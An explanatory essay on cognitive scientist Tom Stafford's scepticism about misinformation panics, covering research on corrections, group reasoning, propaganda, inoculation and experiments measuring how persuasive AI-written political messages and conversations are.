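# Tom Stafford's scepticism about misinformation panics and what it implies for AI-generated content

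## Stafford's case that people are more reasonable than feared

Tom Stafford is a professor of cognitive science at the University of Sheffield who studies learning, bias and reasoning, especially how people reason together. He co-wrote *Mind Hacks*, a popular psychology book, and wrote *For Argument's Sake*, an ebook on the evidence that reason can change minds. On the Mind Hacks blog, he reported findings about overconfidence and bias in posts such as *Believing everyone else is wrong is a danger sign*. He now writes a newsletter, *Reasonable People*. He thinks people respond to evidence and argument more than talk of a gullible public suggests, and has applied this view to political advertising, online propaganda and AI-generated text.

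Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Propaganda is organised communication meant to move a public towards its sponsor's aims, and its content may be true. George (2022) notes in *Since all states do it, is propaganda a problem?* that people mostly use the word as an insult because they associate it with appeals to emotion over accurate information. "Post-truth" is the claim that facts have lost much of their power to shape public opinion.

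### The alarm after 2016

In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Many people who had expected neither result concluded that false content had misled voters. Much of the early evidence was about reach. Jackson (2017), in *You don't need Brexit or Trump conspiracies to worry about Facebook*, reported that Facebook was about to tell a Senate committee that posts from Russia-linked accounts had reached 126 million Americans during and after the election. Twitter had found more than 30,000 such accounts, which had posted 1.4 million tweets in the final stretch of the campaign.

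The scandal over Cambridge Analytica followed. The data firm sold microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to the traits of a small group or a single person. Even at the time, critics argued that its campaigns were little more than marketing hype, according to Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. The fear had some basis in consumer research. Scientific American described work in which matching adverts to people's psychological profiles brought 40% more clicks and 50% more online purchases, but warned that many studies of political persuasion find small effects. The worry has lasted. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, noted that 1,400 experts, policymakers and industry leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, ahead of war.

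A figure like 126 million measures how many people a post may have reached. It doesn't measure how many of them read it, believed it or voted differently because of it, and Stafford is mostly sceptical about those later steps.

He was less sceptical at first. In a 2016 article on echo chambers, which he reposted on Mind Hacks, he warned that closed circles of like-minded people "threaten our democratic conversation" by breaking up the common ground of fact. He blamed homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out information that confirms what one already thinks. He wrote that people tend to dismiss contrary evidence and may even harden their convictions in response, so facts alone were unlikely to win them over.

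Ten years later his position looks very different. In *Reasoning in groups, with human and artificial agents*, the slides for a talk he gave in May, Stafford (2026) included a reserve slide, which he did not plan to show, stating that most misinformation is not seen, not believed or not acted upon. On the same slide he wrote that polarisation is exaggerated, that echo chambers don't exist online and that the backfire effect, the hardening he had described in 2016, is rare. These are slide headings, and he would presumably be less blunt in a paper, but two of them flatly contradict the earlier article. He did already hold in 2016 that human psychology is fixed in its fundamentals but works differently in different environments, and much of his later research looks for the environments in which people reason well.

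### Corrections and bias

The backfire effect was the most worrying part of the older view. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting a political falsehood could strengthen people's belief in it. If that were common, fact-checking would do more harm than good.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested the idea on a much larger scale. In five experiments, they showed more than 10,000 American online participants misleading statements by politicians of both main parties, on 52 topics, and measured whether a correction moved beliefs towards the facts. Stafford reported the results on Mind Hacks while the paper was still in press. Liberals moved significantly in the direction of the correction on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. No ideological group backfired on any issue. For conservatives, the corrections made no detectable difference on about one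 issue in six, which is a much milder failure than backfire. The paper that *Political Behavior* published in 2019 kept the main conclusion that none of the 52 corrections triggered a backfire.

Stafford cautioned that the backfire effect might still occur with other attitudes or in other countries. Later work has supported Wood and Porter on whether corrections backfire, but it gives less reason for broad optimism. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last, since corrections usually improve accuracy. He found that these gains often fade, or are undone when politicians and the media repeat the false claim. (Defenders of the symptom thesis, the view that false beliefs often result from deeper problems such as distrust of institutions, explain the persistence differently.) In a column on the "illusion of truth", Stafford told readers that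 repeating a claim makes it seem more true, whether or not it is. In experiments on correction, everyone in the treatment group also sees the correction, which nobody can guarantee outside an experiment.

People can be biased and still be open to correction, and Stafford's claim is about how bias works and how large it is. One of his favourite examples is a pair of experiments by Charles Lord and colleagues. In the first, people with strong views on the death penalty read evidence for and against it as a deterrent, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. In the second, Lord's team told some participants to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, and told others to ask whether they would have rated each study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction. The instruction to be objective had no effect, but the "consider the opposite"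 instruction removed the bias. Stafford concluded that the participants had wanted the truth all along but lacked a method for finding it. That is a fair reading of this experiment, though few people who meet a political claim online have someone telling them to consider the opposite.

Aiden Gregg and colleagues found in 2017 that people favour a theory when it is their own. Stafford also points out that this preference was far smaller than the same people's response to the evidence for and against the theory. He argues that readers of psychology rarely see this comparison because researchers design experiments to isolate bias. To measure favouritism, for example, they hold the evidence equal, so the experiment can't show how strongly people respond to evidence.

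### Overrating the gullibility of others

For a January 2024 talk listed on his *Talks* page, Stafford described the standard view of the public as odd, because it holds that people are both "hopelessly biased, polarised and resistant to good sense" and easy to manipulate. These claims are in tension, since someone who ignores good arguments should also be able to ignore bad ones. But they can both be true, because a person may be stubborn towards opponents and credulous towards friends, and much partisan misinformation spreads among friends.

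The portrait of a gullible public persuades so many people partly because of the third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described in 1983: people tend to think that media sway others more than themselves. Altay and Acerbi (2024), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, looked for what predicts how dangerous a person thinks misinformation is. In two preregistered experiments, with 600 people in Britain and 601 in the United States, the strongest and most reliable predictor was the third-person effect, above all the belief that distant others are vulnerable. Most people cannot be less gullible than the typical person, so some of this alarm must rest on a mistake. These findings help explain why alarming stories about misinformation are popular, but they don't show that the danger is small.

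In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford discusses research by the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues, who asked political practitioners to predict which campaign messages would persuade voters. The practitioners did no better than members of the public, and they disagreed with one another. Stafford suspects that campaigners assume that what persuades them will also persuade voters unlike them.

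With Charlotte Brand and Daniel Brady, Stafford ran an "ideological Turing test", in which people try to state an opponent's position in terms the opponent would accept as genuine. British partisans were surprisingly good at it across several polarising topics. Stafford reports that those who did it better were also more likely to see the people they disagreed with as moral, informed and rational. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

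### Reasoning with other people

Stafford has contributed most directly to the part of the case that concerns groups. He draws on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved for exchange with others. On their account, people reasoning alone are lazy and one-sided, and find arguments for conclusions they have already reached. This is much less of a defect in conversation, where each person makes the best case for one side and the others look for flaws in it. Together they examine the question more thoroughly than any of them would have alone.

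The standard test is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are E, H, 4 and 7. You have to decide which cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't test the rule, because either a vowel or a consonant behind it would fit.

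About 90% of people get this puzzle wrong alone, according to You Are Not So Smart's *How to create better online environments* (2022), the notes to a podcast episode with Stafford. Stafford and the computer scientists Georgi Karadzhov and Andreas Vlachos had small groups discuss it in online chats. They collected 500 of these conversations in a dataset called DeliData, which Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) used again in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*. Stafford reports that in 64% of the conversations, the members found a better solution than they had identified individually. The remarks that accompanied improvement were often ordinary, such as asking what everybody had put, suggesting that the group go through the cards one by one, or wondering what would happen if the odd number had a vowel behind it.

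More than a third of the groups did not improve, and an improved answer was not always correct. The puzzle also makes discussion look more effective than it would in an argument about immigration, because the puzzle has a provable answer, nobody in the chat has a stake in the wrong one, and nobody is trying to deceive.

Two other lines of work extend the case somewhat beyond Wason's card task. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford reviews experiments by a team in Buenos Aires that asked groups to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups did better when they broke the problem into parts, for example by estimating how many storeys a building that tall would have and how high each storey is, than when they pooled their first guesses. Teaching groups this method improved their estimates by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and people who applied it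 alone did not get the same benefit. Stafford notes that this comparison had only 30 groups on each side, too few for a well-powered study.

The second line is closer to real political argument. Christine de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos studied 213 disagreements among Wikipedia editors, half of which escalated while the rest were resolved. They graded each rebuttal on an eight-step scale from name-calling to refuting an opponent's central point. The quality of the arguments correlated only weakly with whether a dispute ended well. Resolution was more closely associated with coordination, such as asking questions or offering a compromise. The typical editor who posted more than once ranged across four steps of the scale, so the same person argued well at some times and badly at others. This fits Stafford's belief that setting matters, but the weak link between argument quality and resolution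 qualifies his faith in argument.

### Propaganda that does not persuade

Mercier has taken the case for human good sense further than Stafford. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* and in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues from evolution that communication survives only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average. If our ancestors had been easy to fool, they would have done better to stop listening. Humans listen to one another constantly, so they must have ways of checking what they hear, which Mercier calls open vigilance. He infers that mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers or clergy almost never changes opinions much. He thinks people's mistakes more often come from rejecting something true than from accepting something false. Vaccine sceptics, for example, have heard what doctors say and rejected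 it.

One objection is that vigilance evolved among acquaintances and now has to cope with strangers who study persuasion for a living. Mercier accepts that the modern environment is strange, but thinks it mainly makes people more suspicious. That would limit the harm from propaganda, but it could also leave the public misinformed, because suspicious people may reject true information.

In 2024 Stafford devoted an issue of *Reasonable People* to Mercier's claim that propaganda almost never works, and set out to see whether readers could be convinced of it. Judging by his other writings, he is close to Mercier on the size of the effects. In *The truth about digital propaganda*, a New Scientist article, Dommett and Stafford (2024) argued that online political adverts have a small impact on voters, that microtargeting achieves little and that social media feed algorithms have minimal effects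 on polarisation. Stafford is further from Mercier on persuasion in general, accepting that some adverts persuade much better than others and that messages containing facts and evidence do change minds, "just as we'd hope". He says that treating all persuasion as manipulation denies the legitimacy of campaigning and insults the voters it wins over. He takes the same view of AI, calling its persuasiveness "a good thing" in the subtitle of *Language models are persuasive* (2025).

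Yet Stafford does think propaganda is dangerous. He explained why during the Covid-19 lockdowns in *The load-bearing myths of democracy*, which builds on *On digital disinformation and democratic myths*, a 2019 essay by the communication scholar David Karpf. Karpf doubted that online disinformation changes many votes. He was concerned about its effect on politicians, who behave better when they believe that an attentive public is watching and will punish betrayal. The public has never been that attentive, but part of the system depends on politicians believing it is. When disinformation is everywhere, they may lose that belief and have less reason to answer questions honestly or take difficult votes.

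Stafford added two harms of his own. The first is that personalised political content erodes the common ground that democratic discussion needs, because it shows different people different things. He argued that this could do serious damage even while the content's effect on votes remained hard to detect. The second harm, on his argument, comes from exaggerated fear of misinformation. He worried that politicians who think the public irrational will stop trying to find out what it wants and turn to slogans and spectacle. The public conversation will then get worse, which will seem to prove them right.

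One reader commenting on Mercier's essay in the magazine Persuasion wrote that propaganda in an authoritarian state doesn't have to convince anyone, because citizens learn from it what the approved story is and what they had better say in public. Stafford's account is about democracies and does not cover this case.

The argument about indirect harm is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for small direct effects. Wood and Porter could count the issues on which beliefs moved. Neither Karpf nor Stafford measures how far politicians have lost faith in the public, or how much of that loss is due to disinformation rather than opinion polls, consultants or experience. Stafford says that probably nobody can know how many attentive citizens a democracy needs to keep its politicians honest.

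## Whether misinformation is a cause or a symptom

If false content rarely changes minds, something else must explain why so many people believe false things. The best-known explanation comes from Daniel Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex. In *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he argued that misinformation is often "a symptom of societal pathologies", such as distrust of institutions. On this view, someone who already distrusts doctors looks for reasons to refuse a vaccine. If one website disappeared, he would find another or refuse anyway.

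Williams (2022) argues in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* that people often want to believe something for social or emotional reasons but also want to think of themselves as objective, so they need evidence and arguments for the conclusion they prefer. When many people want the same conclusion, pundits and media companies compete for attention, status and money by supplying the arguments. Williams calls this a marketplace of rationalisations. He compares its best producers to defence lawyers, who can't ignore the facts and so slant them. A person can therefore be badly misinformed after reading very little that is strictly false.

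The comparison with lawyers counts partly against Williams, because good lawyers change verdicts. Similarly, a belief that comes with ready-made arguments is presumably easier to adopt and harder to give up. Even on his account, then, content has some effect on what people believe, and the dispute is over how large that effect is.

### How far Stafford agrees

Stafford is sympathetic to the symptom thesis, but he doesn't state it outright in his writing on trust, conspiracy theories or inoculation. He comes closest in *When half the population don't trust*, an issue of his newsletter about a poll that he says still haunts him. About ten days before the 2016 EU referendum, YouGov asked a representative sample of UK voters how much they trusted various groups to talk about leaving or remaining. Among people planning to vote Leave, distrust outweighed trust for every group. They distrusted academics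 least and foreign politicians most.

Stafford calls trust "the soil in which informed beliefs grow". Nobody can check every claim about a remote or complex subject, so everyone has to rely on someone else's judgement, and people who trust no established source are left with what he calls an information void. He suggests that information from people they feel close to fills it. In a study he worked on about pollution in the home, people recognised that scientists were experts but did not always trust them, while they did trust friends and family who they knew were not experts. The belief that an adviser had their interests at heart predicted trust. Social media delivers much information through friends, or through influencers who feel like friends, and Stafford thinks this gives claims undeserved personal backing.

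His account starts from distrust, as Williams's does, but it leaves more room for technology to make things worse. The poll can't show whether distrust or misinformation came first. British newspapers had printed hostile and sometimes false stories about the EU for decades, and those stories may have produced some of the distrust that YouGov measured. Leave voters still trusted some people and, as Stafford points out, gave positive scores to four named individuals, including Boris Johnson and the consumer journalist Martin Lewis.

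Years earlier, on Mind Hacks, Stafford had described conspiracy theories as "a form of maladaptive coping". He was discussing a 2017 review by the psychologist Karen Douglas and colleagues, which found that people who feel uncertain, powerless or excluded are more susceptible to such theories. This fits the view that misinformation is a symptom. But the review also covered experiments in which conspiracy theories about vaccines or climate change left people feeling less in control and more distrustful of government, so the theories may worsen the feelings that make people susceptible to them.

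Stafford complained in the same post that psychologists had no rich account of how anyone gets drawn into a conspiracy theory. Researchers have since supplied part of one. Trinity College Dublin's *Why people embrace conspiracy theories* describes fieldwork among people worried about 5G, Covid-19 and low-traffic neighbourhoods. Belief often began with a traumatic event such as losing a job, and some people then joined a community and became activists. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says in the abstract of his talk *Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* that mistrust makes people vulnerable to misinformation. Imperfect Cognitions (2026), a blog on the philosophy and psychology of belief, traces the appeal of conspiracy theories to collective memories of harm, and warns that interventions which ignore those memories may deepen antagonism. Knasmüller and Brunner (2026) note that social psychologists also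 attribute conspiracy belief partly to personal traits, so neither false content nor failing institutions can fully explain it.

This kind of fieldwork is good for learning the order of events as believers remember them, but it can't show whether they would have reached the same beliefs if nobody had published the theories.

### The case that it is both

*Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, a 2024 comment by Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, argues that the choice between cause and symptom is a false one. It responds to the wider sceptical view, citing Acerbi, Altay and Mercier among others, and does not mention Stafford.

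Tay and colleagues use a counterfactual test of causation, which compares the actual world with one that is the same except that the supposed cause is missing. If misinformation were merely a symptom, the world would be no different without it, which they consider clearly implausible. People do form some false beliefs unaided, such as superstitions and stereotypes. But the belief that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is much too specific for large numbers of people to have arrived at it separately. They think it would hardly have caught on without high-profile media coverage of fraudulent research.

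Tay and colleagues accept that distrust matters too. Suppose a person with little trust in science reads that a vaccine is harmful and believes it. If removing either the claim or the distrust would have left her less misinformed, then both are causes. To decide which is the better explanation, they borrow an example from legal reasoning. A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, but we call the match the cause, because oxygen is nearly always present and the person who struck the match should have expected it to be there. They argue that the public's distrust likewise doesn't excuse someone who spreads falsehoods.

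The analogy is useful, but it can also support the other side. The match explains the fire because it is the unusual ingredient. When a false claim reaches only a few distrustful people in a distrustful country, the claim is the match. But distrust better explains who ends up misinformed if almost everyone has heard the claim and only the distrustful believe it. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that the answer varies from case to case, and they want researchers to work out when each description fits.

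They also argue that distrust and misinformation can reinforce each other over time. Distrust makes a person more receptive to false claims, which then deepen the distrust. Most experiments would not detect this. In a typical study, researchers show a false claim to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and measure the difference shortly afterwards. Both groups have already had years of exposure to false claims, so the study measures the effect of one more and provides little evidence about the accumulated effect of the earlier ones.

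This is a strong reply to the claim that misinformation does nothing, but few people make that claim. Williams qualifies his view with "in many cases", and Altay, quoted in PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, calls misinformation "largely a symptom of deeper problems". Both leave room for some effect. Tay and colleagues need evidence about particular cases to show that the effect is large, and the first obstacle is that most people appear to see little misinformation.

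### How much misinformation people see

*Misinformation on Misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, 2023) lists six misconceptions. One is to treat engagement as belief, since people share and comment on things they don't believe. Another is to overestimate how many people are misinformed. Altay and colleagues argue that people are more often uninformed, meaning they have no settled view, and that surveys overstate false beliefs. They also think misinformation's influence on behaviour is overblown because it often "preaches to the choir".

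The following year, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024), a review in Nature. They rejected three common beliefs: that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is high, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. Nyhan is a political scientist whose early work started the worry about backfire. Co-author David Rothschild, an economist, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is very rare for people to go to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

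J.M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, objected that the review refutes only three very specific claims (Berger, 2024). He has a point, because an average doesn't show how exposure is distributed. If 1% of what a population reads is false, that content could be spread evenly across everyone or concentrated in 1% of people, who read nothing else. Williams thinks conspiracy theorists and extreme partisans read most of it, and he finds this reassuring because they already held their views. It is less reassuring where a minority can do great harm. Measles can start spreading again when vaccination coverage falls below about 95%, so false content would not have to persuade many parents to matter. The two sides mainly differ on whether it persuades parents or merely supplies material to those who had already decided.

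Tay and colleagues also object that researchers who measure exposure count the wrong things. One of the best-known studies, by Nir Grinberg and colleagues, looked only at websites known for publishing fabricated stories. That leaves out slanted reporting in respectable outlets, "paltering" (misleading people with true statements), and claims that spread without their source. Many people who never visited a conspiracy website still picked up the gist of "Pizzagate", the false story of a child-abuse ring linked to Democratic politicians, because it reached mainstream debate. Misinformation can also do harm without being believed. A Republican who correctly sees that a Democrat is talking nonsense may think worse of Democrats in general, just as a Democrat may think worse of Republicans.

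Their best causal evidence concerns cable television. A channel's position in the line-up varies more or less randomly across American localities, and people watch a channel more when it comes early. Researchers led by Andrey Simonov used this variation to separate the effect of watching unreliable news from the prior opinions of the people who choose to watch it. They found that more exposure reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such content reaches only people who already believe it. However, the evidence concerns a whole news diet, of which strictly false claims may have been a small part.

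Williams could accept nearly all of this. In a July 2025 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Misinformation*, he put his objection as a dilemma. If misinformation means clear fabrication, it exists and can do some harm, but it is rare and mostly reaches people already hostile to institutions. If it also includes true but misleading content, it is common and probably influential, but deciding what counts depends heavily on one's values and prior beliefs. His example is an accurate report of deaths linked to a vaccine, which may leave readers thinking vaccines are much more dangerous than they are. He is happy for ordinary citizens to use the word loosely, but he objects when experts use a loose definition to announce scientific findings or justify policy.

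The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about whom to hold responsible. Both think misleading content is widespread and outright fabrication is a small share of what most people read. When Manvir Singh argued for the symptom view in The New Yorker, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained in *The Facts on Misinformation* that he had partly exonerated social media companies and bad actors online. That is a reasonable worry about how people may use the thesis, but it isn't evidence against it. A platform can be to blame for spreading a falsehood even if most of the people who believed it were looking for something like it.

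### Training people to spot it

Training people to resist false content makes sense if that content causes false beliefs, but if distrust is the deeper problem, training that makes people more suspicious could do harm.

Inoculation, or prebunking, means training people to recognise misleading techniques before they meet them. The social psychologist William McGuire first proposed that a weak dose of propaganda, with a warning, could protect people against stronger propaganda. He was responding to American alarm over prisoners of war who chose to go to China after the Korean War. Williams notes in Boston Review that only 21 of the thousands of prisoners defected, some probably to avoid a court martial. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, revived the theory. He told The Psychologist that if misinformation behaves like a virus, "then we can also create a vaccine". In his team's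 best-known game, Bad News, players run a fake-news business and earn badges for mastering six techniques: discrediting, emotion, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling.

Williams's main objection to the virus model is that false claims have no "DNA", meaning no internal feature that distinguishes them from true ones. Emotion, polarisation and allegations of conspiracy don't show that a claim is false. Martin Luther King's speeches were emotional, feminists and anti-racists have polarised opinion, and senior members of the Catholic Church really did conspire to hide child abuse. A claim's truth depends on the world, so nobody can establish it by studying only the claim's style. Williams adds that nobody wants to catch a virus, whereas many people look for misinformation that suits them. He accepts that a warning about a specific false claim may help, but doubts that anyone can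 learn to detect falsehood in general.

Stafford lists this critique as further reading in *Helping people spot misinformation*, but the newsletter itself is about the evidence. He approaches it through signal detection theory, which he calls the greatest gift psychology ever gave the world. The theory grew out of wartime studies of radar operators. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will never miss a plane but will raise many false alarms, so measuring his skill requires knowing both how many planes he catches and how often he mistakes static for a plane. For readers of news, discrimination is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias is the general readiness to call items false. A reader can catch more false stories by getting better at telling them from true ones, or merely by becoming more willing to call items false.

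The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It equals z(share of false items flagged) minus z(share of true items flagged), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If people flag 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones before training, the z values are 0.25 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1.

| | False headlines flagged | True headlines flagged | d′ |
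|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After training, if people are only more suspicious | 71% | 29% | 1.1 |
| After training, if people discriminate better | 71% | 20% | 1.4 |

A researcher who reported only the first column would find the same success in both cases. But if 50 out of every 1,000 headlines are false, training that only makes people more suspicious leads them to catch five or six more false headlines and wrongly reject about 85 more true ones. The low exposure figures matter here because the rarer misinformation is, the more true headlines generally suspicious people reject for each false one they catch.

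In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from earlier inoculation studies with these methods and found the pattern in the table's second row, in which players became more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. The next year Emma Hoes and colleagues published an independent study with new data, and Stafford reports that it also found more scepticism without better discrimination. The established methods that Hoes's team examined were fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, although Stafford presents the study as a test of inoculation. Its finding that well-meant warnings can make people more suspicious in general is serious, but it is weaker evidence about games like Bad News than he suggests.

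The proponents answered in 2025, when Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden and Lewandowsky, applied signal detection to 33 of their group's experiments, with more than 37,000 participants. For each condition, they plotted the share of false items that people flagged against the share of true items they wrongly flagged, across the full range of possible bias towards or against flagging. The curve for trained participants was closer to perfect performance at every point than the curve for untrained participants. Simchon's team concluded that inoculation improves discernment "without inducing response bias", and that governments and platforms could expand it without fear of spreading distrust.

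Stafford praised the report's open data, open code and preregistration, and said it had moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He kept some doubt because every experiment came from the same extended research group. If the experiments all shared a flaw, such as fake headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, more experiments like them would not remove it. He compared this with anecdotes, which don't become good evidence when you collect a lot of them, and concluded that 33 similar studies shouldn't count for 33 times as much as one contrary report.

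Two years before the meta-analysis, Williams had described this kind of flaw. Van der Linden's team wrote many of the false test items themselves to illustrate the techniques the game teaches. One was a tweet saying that a small group of rich bankers was manipulating the Bitcoin exchange rate. In one experiment the only two true headlines were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Brexit, which almost everybody already knew about, so even a much more suspicious reader would have accepted them. Signal detection can't correct for this, because if the false items all use the techniques and the true items don't, d′ measures how well people recognise the techniques. It will rise whether or not they have become better at recognising falsehood.

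Researchers still need to find out how many of the 33 experiments have this weakness. A laboratory outside the group could test the same training on a sample of stories that people had actually come across, including false stories told calmly and true ones told emotionally. But Tay and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, point out that experiments with large sets of items are practical only for headlines and tweets. Long articles and videos may persuade more people, and researchers have rarely tested whether the training helps against those.

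## Whether AI-written text changes what people believe

Researchers can test whether AI-written text changes beliefs more easily than they can trace the effects of whatever people happen to read. A large language model, an AI system trained on text to write and converse, will generate arguments for almost any position on request, so researchers can run randomised experiments on almost any topic. They usually report a persuasive effect, which is the average difference in stated opinion between people who received a message and a comparison group who did not. If agreement with a policy averages 55 out of 100 among people who saw the message and 45 among those who didn't, the effect is 10 points. Many small shifts could produce the same number, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

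### Articles and adverts

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues collected their data in December 2021 using GPT-3. They took six articles, each on a different topic, from covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each original article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person answered on four topics without reading an article and on the other two after reading one.

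| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from a better prompt | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from a better prompt | 52.7% |

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that propagandists could create convincing content with little effort. They thought their estimates might be too low, because models were improving and a real campaign could show people many articles.

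In a quick review that shares the study's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Stafford praised the team's methods and was 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated the study. But he doubted that it had measured persuasion. Participants clicked through some screens and marked a five-point scale straight afterwards, and nobody checked whether they would bet on their answers or vote differently. Someone with no stake in the matter might have reasoned that a claim could be true because they had just been told it. He also dismissed the 52.7% figure, because keeping only the best-performing articles is bound to raise the average.

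Stafford is right about the statistics, although a propagandist could also test several versions and keep the best. His other objection answers less of the worry than he suggests. Probably few Americans had a view on Saudi money for the wall, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to an article about it, but a reasonable reader who trusts a false report is still misinformed, at least for a while.

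The other early worry was about tailoring. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warned in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that language models could create a "manipulation machine", which would infer people's personalities from what they read and write adverts to match, without human involvement. Across four studies, people judged political adverts more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality, specifically their openness to experience. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the researchers found that the advantage persisted despite a warning. However, the original studies measured how persuasive people judged the adverts to be, which is weaker evidence than a change in their opinions.

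Stafford replotted the team's data to compare the sizes of the effects. People differed enormously in how persuasive they found the adverts. The differences between adverts were smaller, and the gain from tailoring was much smaller still. A campaign can't make stubborn voters easy to persuade, but it can choose its adverts, and Stafford argues that it would gain far more by finding a good advert than by tailoring a mediocre one.

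Most of the later evidence supports Stafford. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 use personal data to write messages for individual users. The messages were persuasive, but no more so on average than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage to tailoring. Researchers still disagree, however. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, wrote that most scholars accept that microtargeting is persuasive, but noted disagreement over whether groups respond differently to the same message.

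*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which, on average, AI was about as persuasive as people. The results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI wrote a single message or held a conversation.

### Conversations

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published a study in Nature of persuasion through conversation with AI. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the design in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual, and to tailor its case to the person's stated preferences. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, with larger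 shifts among people who had opposed that candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people presumably had settled views.

Lin's team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. They concluded that dialogues with AI "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025).

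The study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. To find out what made the models persuasive, the team randomly gave them one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6, the highest of the eight. Two techniques from psychology, moral reframing (recasting an issue in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange about personal experience), did worse than the instruction simply to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added 0.43 points on average,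 and no method of tailoring added more than one point.

Stafford called both studies good news because the models persuaded as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, while the "grab-bag" of tricks from psychology mattered less. In his view, it would have been a bad sign for human reason if the models had worked by exploiting hidden psychological triggers. He pointed out that Lin's team had told their models to be civil and to argue from evidence, so it was not surprising that they did. The Science study supports his view better, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random.

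He also played down the size of the effects, and the papers only partly support him. He wrote that the models "didn't unambiguously outperform a static message", which is wrong for the Science study. In that study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message written by the same model instead of a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, gaps of roughly 3 and 3.6 points that are very unlikely to be due to chance. Stafford's claim may have been a slip, because he had written in the previous paragraph that dialogue is more persuasive than broadcast.

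The remark fits other research better. Argyle and colleagues found that neither interaction nor tailoring had a clear advantage over a generic message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies and found no sign that the chatbot was more persuasive. This counts against Vargiu and Nai's view that conversation with AI can move opinion more than most campaign tools. Vargiu and Nai compared effects from separate studies, whereas Chen and colleagues tested the chatbot and the videos in the same experiment.

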